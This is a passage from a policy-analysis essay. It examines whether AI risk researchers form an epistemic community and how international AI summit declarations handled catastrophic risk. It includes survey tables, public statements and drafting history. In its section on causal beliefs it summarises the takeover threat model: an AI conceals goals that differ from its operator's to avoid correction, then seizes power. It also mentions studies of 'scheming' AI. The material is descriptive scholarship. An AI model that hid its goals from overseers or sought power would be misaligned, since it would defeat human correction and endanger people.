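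The result changes if tests can miss a dangerous model, as real tests can. The worst outcome of testing is then also −1,000, and because maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, an imperfect safeguard counts for nothing. Only a ban rules out disaster, but it gives up ten points. If those points stand for medicines or economic growth that a poor country badly needs, its government does not meet Gardiner's condition of caring little about them, and the principle no longer yields a recommendation.

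Most real choices about frontier AI involve safeguards that reduce a danger without removing it. Sunstein's version of the precautionary principle handles these choices better because a margin of safety can be larger or smaller. But applying it requires deciding which harms are catastrophic enough to qualify, which the governments at Bletchley did not attempt.

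## Whether AI risk researchers form an epistemic community that shares precaution

Governments that leave "catastrophic" undefined must rely on someone's judgment of which dangers qualify, and AI risk researchers have been especially insistent in offering theirs. Under Haas's theory, experts form an epistemic community if they share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy enterprise. AI risk researchers nearly share values but agree less about causes, evidence and remedies. Their public statements also differ over precaution. In some they demand proof of safety before development continues, while in others they ask for effort in proportion to the risk, or just for more research.

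### Who counts as a member

The number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to join the field.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares belonging to the AI safety community to being a progressive or a conservative, because it depends on shared concerns and involves no formal step. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI conflicts with how people in the field think and talk. Someone who tests a hiring tool for racial bias would be a member of the community under that definition, but not if membership required a focus on severe harm.

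The narrower boundary guarantees some agreement, because people who think severe harm is very unlikely have little reason to work on it. The chart of the ozone community had a similar weakness, because it listed sympathetic American negotiators as members.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, whose work Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) has presented, call the group an epistemic community. They studied how it combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge, looking at four places where members produce and spread ideas: online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They define an epistemic community by its shared values and methods. That covers only about half of Haas's test, so their use of the term doesn't settle whether the group passes it.

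### Values

Many members came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the movement makes up a small part of global health work but dominates AI safety. Its best-known donor, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on the transition to very powerful AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

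Survey answers also suggest that AI risk researchers have common values, which their common donors alone don't prove. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers to six of them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

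| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
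| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers responded very differently from everyone else to most of these statements. But every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their agreement might reflect shared training more than the views of the wider field.

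Even so, Haas required only that members hold values that give them a reason to act, and a strong concern for humanity's long-term survival does that. Members differ mostly on marginal cases. For example, in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026, some respondents didn't count a future run by AI as a disaster if it preserved human values.

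### Causal beliefs

The group's best-known account of disaster begins when someone builds a highly capable AI system whose goals don't quite match its operator's. The system hides the difference to avoid being corrected, then seizes control, because power is useful for almost any goal. Researchers call the tendency of different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps "instrumental convergence". In Field's sample, 63 percent had never heard of the term or had heard of it but didn't know even a little about it.

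Not everyone inside the field accepts this account. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in 2024, reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted the takeover story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. Not every topic came up in every interview, so the other eight can't be counted on either side. Some interviewees worried more about instability, extreme inequality, or people gradually losing influence as institutions collapsed. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest and most pessimistic organisations in the field, was available for an interview, so the range of opinion in the field was probably wider.

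The leaders surveyed in February 2026 still disagreed widely about the probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent, but individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people answered 70 percent or more.

They also disagreed about which route to disaster deserves more effort. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into the danger that people will use AI to take power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The group as a whole leaned very slightly towards putting fewer resources into takeover by AI itself, mainly because of respondents who expect AGI later. The two dangers can require opposite policies. Putting the most capable models under one government's control might make a runaway system less likely, but it would also give that government a powerful tool of repression.

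Critics of the survey thought it understated these divisions. One commenter said the invitation list was heavily selected for a particular outlook and guessed that it represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. Another named five other clusters, including the people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause, and a group around Anthropic that is more favourable to racing ahead.

AI risk researchers can give widely different probabilities and still be an epistemic community, since ozone scientists also disagreed about how much damage to expect. But the ozone scientists agreed that chlorine caused the damage, so cutting CFC emissions had to help. Haas's criterion includes beliefs about which policies lead to which results, and AI risk researchers have no remedy that they accept as widely as ozone scientists accepted cutting CFCs.

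### Tests of validity

Haas didn't require a community's tests of validity to be good ones, so working outside academic journals weakens the group's claim to be an epistemic community less than it first appears. Much of its research comes out as preprints or as posts on LessWrong, an online forum that many alignment researchers use. Speed is one reason. The head of one safety organisation told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world."

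The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors who have earned the trust of existing members. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. This way of admitting people comes close to Haas's idea of criteria that members define for themselves.

Members don't consistently apply the standards that their own arguments call for, however. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research has to show that a dangerous behaviour is absent, which is much harder than showing that a capability is present. A system that passes 99.9 percent of tests might still fail catastrophically in the remaining 0.1 percent. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices that such a task would require:

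- nine had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk;
- four reported worst-case or adversarial results;
- one met the standard for openness;
- one met the standard for complete reporting;
- none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim.

Navaie coded the ten papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share with independent verification could be as high as about 28 percent. That would still be low for a field whose researchers tell governments to demand independent scrutiny of companies.

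Without such checks, members are unlikely to encounter the findings that, by Haas's test, should make them withdraw from the debate. Transformer describes a paper that compared research on "scheming" AI with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which enthusiastic scientists saw more than was there. The paper treated scheming as a serious danger and called for stricter evidence for that reason.

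*The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023), a study of space debris, reports the criticism that Haas's criteria for an epistemic community leave out experts' professional interests and the strategic interests of their countries. Many AI risk researchers work for AI companies or depend on a few donors, and these ties can create conflicting incentives. Donors may reward alarm, while a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" at OpenAI than claims about its downsides.

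### A policy enterprise

The group has many practices aimed at the problem, including training programmes, model evaluations, prize competitions and advice to governments. Its leaders increasingly want to work on politics. Respondents to the February 2026 survey were asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, and their leading answers were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

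AI risk researchers agree less about what to ask politicians for. Field's survey included few safety researchers, but most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". However, some of FAR.AI's interviewees thought the movement had been wrong to support the leading AI companies, because they thought this had fuelled a race, while others thought it had been wrong to campaign for a pause. One leader in the 2026 survey wanted much more effort on a slowdown, pause or moratorium and regretted that the questionnaire had no category for this.

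*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) had earlier applied Haas's concept to AI researchers as a whole. It judged them fairly coherent in pressing companies and governments to take military and societal effects seriously. But it reported doubts about whether experts on military AI were as coherent as the arms-control specialists behind the limits on anti-ballistic missiles. Those specialists had a particular treaty to promote, while AI risk researchers share a problem and institutions but have no equivalent proposal that nearly all of them support.

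### What other AI researchers believe

A government deciding how much weight to give AI risk researchers will want to know whether other AI specialists share their fears. The two largest surveys seem to have found opposite results.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave advanced AI at least a 10 percent chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the estimates of the 1,321 people who answered one version of the question. Their median was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up.

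In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers what one thing worried them most and analysed 4,260 replies from the summer of 2024. Malicious use came first, at nearly 11 percent. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and 4 percent named alignment and control. About 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

These results are compatible because Grace and colleagues asked how likely an outcome was, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked what was most on people's minds. A researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about fake news, which already exists.

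Each side also criticises the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides how unsure they are. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, replies in its *FAQ* that its response rate was 15 percent, against 4 percent for O'Donovan and colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that figure matches the share of invitees who started the questionnaire, and the replies they analysed came from about 4 percent of invitees.

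The newest large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), suggests that fear of catastrophe now extends well beyond specialists in extinction risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance.

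A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe in the study, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The 18 risks also include environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, as well as loss of control. An official could therefore cite the study in support of a precautionary rule without accepting any of AI risk researchers' claims about loss of control.

### Public statements from Asilomar to Singapore

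Surveys record what individuals think, while joint statements show what they will sign together. Three kinds of demand recur in the group's main statements.

| Statement | Main demand | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Plan for risks in line with their expected impact | Proportionate effort |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Halt the largest training runs; continue only with justified confidence | Proof of safety first |
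| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Proportionate effort |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | Developers show that they won't cross agreed red lines | Proof of safety first |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until scientists broadly agree it is safe | Proof of safety first |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Fund and share safety research | Research |

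In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and others to Asilomar, California, where they agreed on 23 principles. One is that planning and mitigation for catastrophic and existential risks should be proportionate to the expected impact. Two others are more precautionary. The first is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's capabilities, since experts have no consensus on them, and the second is that systems that improve or copy themselves must be under strict controls.

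The same institute's letter of March 2023 went much further. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, with greater confidence required for larger possible effects. This standard would shift the burden of proof to developers. The companies did not pause, and as Frazier notes, the letter did nothing to slow AI.

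Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Hinton, Bengio and many others in signing a much weaker text, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no measures for reducing that risk, and several companies signed it while training their next models.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. They said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross these lines. In Venice that September, they asked that developers make a high-confidence argument for safety before deploying models above set thresholds. This is a strong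 form of precaution, but it applies only to the most capable systems.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is the most demanding. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and strong public support. Politicians, religious leaders and celebrities signed alongside scientists, so the statement is better evidence of a political coalition than of a community of experts.

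The Singapore Consensus came out of scientific meetings in 2025 and 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of rival AI companies and officials from several governments. Casper and Mindermann describe it as "not a policy document". The 2025 edition covered risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control after deployment; the 2026 edition added society's resilience to failures and misuse. The contributors wanted research into thresholds and red lines, but did not propose that anyone stop at a particular one. They also observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so research would not be enough without stronger incentives for developers.

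Many of the same people backed these very different texts. Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter, helped to convene the international dialogues, signed the superintelligence statement and sat on the steering committee in Singapore. Their views presumably didn't change from one text to the next, but the demands depend on who else has to agree, and they weaken as companies and governments join. A campaign letter can call for a ban because people who object don't have to sign it, while a consensus report needs wording that OpenAI, Huawei and the Indian technology ministry can all accept.

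### Precaution and expected value

Much of AI risk researchers' reasoning is closer to ordinary risk management than to precaution, because it weights each possible loss by its probability to get an expected value. Saeri and colleagues cite this rule from ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, and the Asilomar principle on catastrophic risk follows the same logic.

If an AI system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be 8 million deaths, and a measure that halved the chance would save 4 million lives on average. Someone who reasons this way can support very expensive safeguards while thinking disaster almost certainly won't happen.

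Precaution can lead to the same safeguards without the figure of 1 in 1,000, as long as the harm is plausible.

The two approaches diverge if the same system would also certainly save 10 million lives through new medicines. The expected benefits would then exceed the expected deaths, so a strict expected-value calculation would support release. Most defenders of precaution would not accept that the medicines offset a threat to everyone, at least until the developer had reduced that threat.

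Expected-value reasoning sometimes demands more caution than the precautionary principle. Suppose a threat is given a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing extinction, based on pure speculation. A precautionary rule that requires scientific plausibility, like the one UNESCO's ethics commission proposed in 2005, would set the threat aside. But someone who calculates expected value and thinks future generations could number ten million billion people gets an expected loss of a million lives, and has to take the threat seriously. When the stakes are large enough, expected-value reasoning is more prone than precaution to letting far-fetched scenarios dominate policy, though critics often accuse precaution of this.

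Despite these differences, people who reason in either way can sign a declaration that AI has the potential for catastrophic harm and that governments should give it priority. One group reads "potential" as a small probability of an enormous loss, while the other reads it as a threat that science hasn't settled. Both can accept the wording because it doesn't specify how likely the harm is or what would count as enough action. For the same reason, readers can't tell from the wording alone which principle the drafters held.

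A better indication is what would end the duty to act. Under expected-value reasoning, a convincing estimate that the probability of harm is tiny would usually be enough, without proof that the technology is safe. Under a strong precautionary rule, the restriction stays until someone shows that the technology is safe. By this test, the superintelligence statement is precautionary, the Asilomar principle on catastrophic risk is not, and the extinction-risk statement could be either.

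The group's habits suggest that its members reason mostly in terms of expected value. They forecast dates and probabilities, interview and survey each other about them, and often came from a movement built on comparing how much good different actions do. But some prominent members have explicitly argued for precaution, as Bengio did before the Paris summit. Navaie describes the burden of proof in alignment as precautionary, because a catastrophe would be irreversible and researchers can't ethically test for one by causing it.

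The choice between the two principles may matter little to many members, because a 25 percent chance of disaster, the leaders' median estimate, would justify severe restrictions under either. Precaution matters most for persuading people who reject that estimate, including ministers who have none of their own.

### Rival groups of experts

Researchers in AI ethics, who study problems such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable decisions, object to the idea that one community represents expert opinion on AI. There is fairly good evidence that they form a separate group from AI safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their vocabulary and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics,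 and that 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two fields.

The two fields are less divided than they appear from those numbers. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used some vocabulary from both, although a single incidental keyword could be enough to count. Interviewees in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought the two communities had the same goals and different methods. One complaint was that "the safety groups have money and presence".

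The ethics researchers think attention to unlikely future disasters draws talent and political effort, as well as money, away from harm that AI already does. Much of that harm falls on marginalised people, who in effect have to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative threat. When a system causes harm, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified goal, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask who built the system, whose history is in the data, and who had no say. These views, together with their own research methods and campaigns for accountability, give AI ethics researchers a reasonable claim to be a second epistemic community by Haas's criteria.

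Roytburg and Miller are too optimistic in seeing common ground in broad support for the 2023 pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other well-known ethics researchers publicly criticised the letter calling for the pause for focusing on hypothetical dangers and neglecting what companies were already doing. They also wanted regulation, but of different things and for different reasons.

Sceptics of catastrophic risk are another group of experts, who tend to see AI as a tool that people can control. In Field's survey, experts who held this view also tended to think that the dangers were overstated and that AI systems could be reliably switched off. O'Donovan and colleagues, who share much of this outlook, cite a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They want policymakers to spend less time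 speculating and to work on problems that already worry the public. Both surveys predate the Hugging Face breach of 2026, so they can't show how many sceptics have since changed their minds about control.

Defenders of the epistemic-community label can reply that Haas never required a community to be without rivals. Whale specialists competed with industry managers and environmental campaigners, and ozone scientists disagreed for years about their models. If having critics disqualified a group, very few epistemic communities would be left to study.

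The reply successfully defends the label, but AI differs from the earlier cases. Under Haas's criteria, the whaling managers and campaigners were interest groups, so a government could decline to treat them as experts. AI ethics researchers and many of the sceptics have academic standing, methods and evidence of their own. In the ozone case, measurements over Antarctica eventually removed most of the doubt about the cause. No measurement has yet done the same for extinction by AI, and some of the rivals deny that it makes sense to try to measure the probability of extinction.

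## Where the wording came from: the explanations tested

AI risk researchers were one of several groups of experts competing for governments' attention, and their concerns appear in some declarations but not others. Four explanations could account for this, and all four can be partly true. Each leads to different expectations about the texts, so evidence against one need not count against the rest.

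### Four explanations and what to look for

The most direct explanation is that AI risk researchers supplied the ideas. They had written about misaligned and dangerously capable systems for years, so they already had an account of the danger when ChatGPT surprised the public in late 2022. *Activism by the AI Community* takes from Cross five conditions under which an epistemic community tends to have influence: the issue is uncertain and in the public eye; the community has access to decision-makers; the policy field is coherent; the community acts at an early or technocratic stage; and it is more credible and united than its competitors.

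Alternatively, international organisations may have drawn on their own traditions. The OECD had long experience with product safety and digital security, and UNESCO had its own definition of precaution. Officials could have written about harm by reusing agreed language, without needing outside experts.

Host governments and companies may also have found the wording useful. A host sets the agenda and wants the summit to be remembered for something. Leading AI companies could gain from talk of catastrophe if it led to rules that only they could meet, or if it distracted people from harm their products already cause.

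Finally, after the public alarm of spring 2023, negotiators may have settled on wording that everyone could sign. A phrase like "catastrophic harm" is easier to agree on if nobody has to define it.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk researchers | Terms found only in their papers; contact with drafters; measures that cost companies something | The same wording where researchers had no contact with drafters |
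| Institutional tradition | Phrases from the organisation's earlier texts | Terms with no precedent in those texts |
| Hosts and companies | Wording that changes with the host; voluntary measures | Duties that the leading companies resisted |
| Drafting after public alarm | Grave nouns and weak verbs in all the texts of the same months | Texts of the same months that differ sharply |

### Warnings before 2023

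The OECD Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation fit the institutional explanation well, because most of their wording on harm came from older fields such as product safety and environmental ethics.

But neither adopted text mentions catastrophe. UNESCO's experts had dropped the idea from their own draft in 2020, so it was available three years before Bletchley.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes something similar in Britain. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators". The National AI Strategy of 2021 concentrated on problems such as bias and job losses, but a section at the end proposed future work on catastrophic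 risks. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021), published the same year, examined how officials in Britain, the US Congress, the UN and the EU perceived such dangers.

Officials had therefore heard the warnings well before 2023, and no joint text changed as a result. If the availability of these ideas had been enough to produce the wording, it should have appeared sooner.

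### The spring of 2023

In March 2023 the British government still thought it "premature" to regulate the models behind chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause came out that month, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May. When the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

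The public seems to have been worried too. *Taking control* (2023), a policy report by campaigners against extinction risk, cites YouGov polls in which 83 percent thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event and 82 percent preferred to slow AI development. The figures come from organisations that wanted stricter rules, so they are better evidence that people would agree with a worrying statement than that people thought much about AI.

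This timing supports the explanation based on public alarm, but AI risk researchers had helped cause it. Many of them signed both the letter and the statement, which then became reasons for governments to act. The first and last explanations are therefore hard to separate in Bletchley's case.

Company executives also signed the extinction statement, and three of them met Sunak that May: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Accounts of the meeting differ on whether the companies promoted the idea of a summit to the government or the prime minister was responding to a public warning. Ritchie and colleagues report that the executives discussed how severe existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. According to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*, Sunak surprised them by raising the risks, asked why they had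 signed such a worrying statement, and invited them to the summit.

TIME's version is slightly hard to fit with the dates. The statement came out at the end of May, so either the meeting took place in the last two days of the month or Sunak knew about the statement before its release.

Britain also had its own reasons to host a summit. The Lords committee had suggested in 2018 that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI. After leaving the EU, the country wanted an international role, and Sunak hoped to make it the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". In 2023 the subject of the summit changed from ethical use to safety.

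Researchers had access to officials that year. For example, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who had worked at Cambridge's centre on existential risk, spent much of her time advising the British government, according to TIME.

### The vocabulary of Bletchley and Seoul

Some of the Bletchley wording is clearly the language of AI risk research. Governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The older OECD and UNESCO texts don't use "alignment" in this sense. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) sets the sentence beside statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which also pair misuse with loss of control.

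"Frontier AI" became common in 2023 through a debate about regulating the most capable models. Markus Anderljung, first author of a leading paper in that debate, later co-wrote the history of British policy, so that history's account of the term comes from a participant. Within months, the British government had renamed its AI taskforce after the term, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had formed the Frontier Model Forum. Diplomats at Bletchley could therefore have picked up the term from researchers, companies or the British government.

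Some people in the field chose their words with officials in mind. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* compares terms such as "frontier AI" and "AGI" for readers who talk to non-specialists, including readers trying to improve government policy. It aims to help them avoid terms with needlessly negative connotations for a particular audience. Such choices make influence harder to detect, because a term that sounds natural to a minister looks less like a borrowed one.

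The Seoul Ministerial Statement is easier to judge, because "autonomous replication and adaptation" had no plausible source outside research on AI risk.

Schneier on Security (2023) suggests that readers can tell which camp is behind a declaration by whether it frames AI's dangers in terms of safety, ethics, security or economics. By that test, the Bletchley Declaration would belong to the safety camp. But John Tasioulas, a philosopher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, noticed that the declaration stretched "safety" to include human rights and the UN's development goals. One of his guesses was that somebody wanted a politically neutral notion "under which different factions could gather".

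Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that states will never fully agree on a definition of AI safety, partly because of politics and partly because safety isn't a single thing. Under the drafting explanation, negotiators would find it easier to agree on a word if each delegation could keep its own meaning.

Public alarm can't explain why the Bletchley declaration differs from two other texts from the same months. The G7 countries, all of which also signed at Bletchley, released a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) finds that the code and the Bletchley declaration both stress general-purpose AI, but that Bletchley puts additional emphasis on the risks of "frontier" models. In December the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, adopted a declaration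 in New Delhi. *AI Safety* (2024), an academic critique of the new enthusiasm for safety, describes that declaration as more favourable to innovation than Bletchley's and reads it as implying that some compromises on safety may be necessary.

Many of the same governments agreed to these texts within about two months, under the same public pressure. If alarm and bargaining alone explained the wording, the texts should have been more alike. The obvious differences between the negotiations are who hosted them, who advised the host and what the meeting was for.

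### What researchers asked for and did not get

Governments can use researchers' vocabulary without committing to much, so a stricter test is whether they also adopted the researchers' proposals. Before Bletchley, *Taking control* made three requests of governments, and the scientists at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety made another.

| Request in 2023 | Result in the Bletchley Declaration |
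|---|---|
| Recognise the risk of extinction | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", with no mention of extinction |
| Acknowledge the need for limits on the scale of AI systems | No limits |
| Commit to building advanced AI in a joint international project | Support for a research network |
| Have developers spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety | No figure |

Governments accepted a milder description of the danger and left out any measure that would have placed a heavy burden on the leading companies. A paper by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues makes a similar criticism of all the AI initiatives of autumn 2023. Officials spoke of a turning point in history, but the results were voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and "light-touch" institutes.

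Sunak's speech just before the summit contains the same mismatch. He said that only the developers were testing frontier models, and that nobody should rely on companies "marking their own homework". He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how it could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet fully understand. His government accepted the researchers' warning but used uncertainty as a reason to postpone legislation, which Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration tells states not to do.

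Sunak did change policy in other ways. His government had set up a £100 million taskforce, mainly to give Britain its own AI capabilities. It then redirected the taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, to lead it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tested models before release. However, taxpayers bore most of the cost, and companies gave access to their models voluntarily.

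The five conditions for influence fit this result fairly well. In 2023 the issue was uncertain and prominent, the researchers had access, and the summit was too new to have established practices. The researchers agreed more about the danger than about the remedy, and governments adopted what the researchers agreed on. The fit is only suggestive, because someone who already knows the outcome can interpret conditions like "coherent" and "credible" to match it.

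### When the hosts wanted something else

Expert warnings were not sufficient to secure the wording on severe risk, which did not survive in Paris and New Delhi even though the warnings continued. By then researchers also had an official scientific report, working relations with several governments and a clear idea of what they wanted from the summits.

A month before the Paris meeting, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, asked governments to secure the future of the summit series and turn its early successes into lasting frameworks. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) made a longer proposal in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, after consulting organisers of earlier summits at a workshop. Its 30 authors included Yoshua Bengio and people from Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute and Chinese research institutes, though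 not every author endorsed every recommendation.

Velasco and colleagues wanted the series to keep governing advanced AI as its core. A small group of leading AI countries would set that part of the agenda, and the host would run a second, broader track on AI in the public interest. Three successive hosts would plan together so that one country couldn't easily change the focus of the series. The Paris and New Delhi declarations kept the breadth of the second track but not the core.

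The memo also suggests that hosts differed because the first ones had expertise in the safety of advanced AI, which later hosts might not share to the same degree. On this view, researchers matter most when they already work in or near the host government. But expertise can't be the whole reason, because France has many AI specialists and its organisers still chose to play down safety.

The hosts' interests fit the evidence better. RUSI describes the Paris summit as a successful fundraiser at which President Macron presented a "third way" in AI governance, led by neither the United States nor China. eTrade for all defends the French choice, arguing that Paris usefully ended Bletchley's focus on risk and balanced the dangers of AI better. India wanted access and development. The wording changed with each host, while the scientific case for concern did not weaken.

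Fading public alarm may also have contributed, since the panic of mid-2023 had passed. Events in 2026 fit this explanation. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and in November a group of governments returned to the risks of frontier models in a joint statement. Haas expected governments to turn to experts after a shock, but other events in those four months could also explain the statement, and a single case is weak evidence.

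Researchers seem to have determined much of what governments wrote about severe risk, but they had far less influence over whether governments wrote about it at all.

### Studies of the change in language

Scholars have begun to study this change, mostly by analysing what people said. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) studies the language of AI company executives using critical discourse analysis, which looks for relations of power in speech and writing. It dates the start of the change to Seoul, where governments added innovation to the agenda, and treats Paris as the point when a new consensus for action and opportunity set in. It attributes the change to a combination of technological, commercial and political forces.

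"Consensus" is too strong, because Britain complained that the Paris text neglected national security and many researchers objected to it. But the earlier starting date is useful, because the Seoul leaders' declaration did not mention severe harm either, and it came nine months before Paris and before the change of government in Washington.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of safety testing, notes that Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, as the hosts did from the names of the summits. Each change had its own cause, but all moved attention away from checking models for catastrophic risk before release. Separate causes make a coordinated retreat less likely, although a shared fear of falling behind economically could underlie several of them.

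Kalish's William & Mary thesis, *Existential Risk* (2025), applies the theory of epistemic communities directly. Kalish uses case studies of the United States and China from 2015 to 2024 to examine why the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence. Kalish argues that the movement had many attributes of an epistemic community, but that competition between great powers pushed it aside. The United States was open to regulation under President Biden but then turned to deregulation, and China put ideological conformity and national security first.

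This explanation fits Washington and Beijing better than it fits the summits. France and India were not competing to lead the world in AI, and China signed the declarations in Paris and New Delhi. Still, Macron's "third way" shows that a middle power can also treat AI mainly as a contest.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examines 25 speeches and documents from government agencies, scientific organisations and the media. It distinguishes the language of threat, which is used to name an adversary and justify extraordinary measures, from the language of risk, which is used to support prevention through ordinary regulation. This distinction helps explain Britain's move from "safety" to "security" in 2025. Ministers can blame a security threat on a hacker or a foreign state, but a model that escapes control may have been built by a company they are trying to attract to Britain.

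Discourse analysis can show that speakers changed their vocabulary and suggest whose interests the change served. It is weaker evidence of motives, because people with different reasons often use the same words. Interviews with the diplomats who drafted the declarations would be better evidence of where a phrase came from.

### Did talk of catastrophe serve the leading companies?

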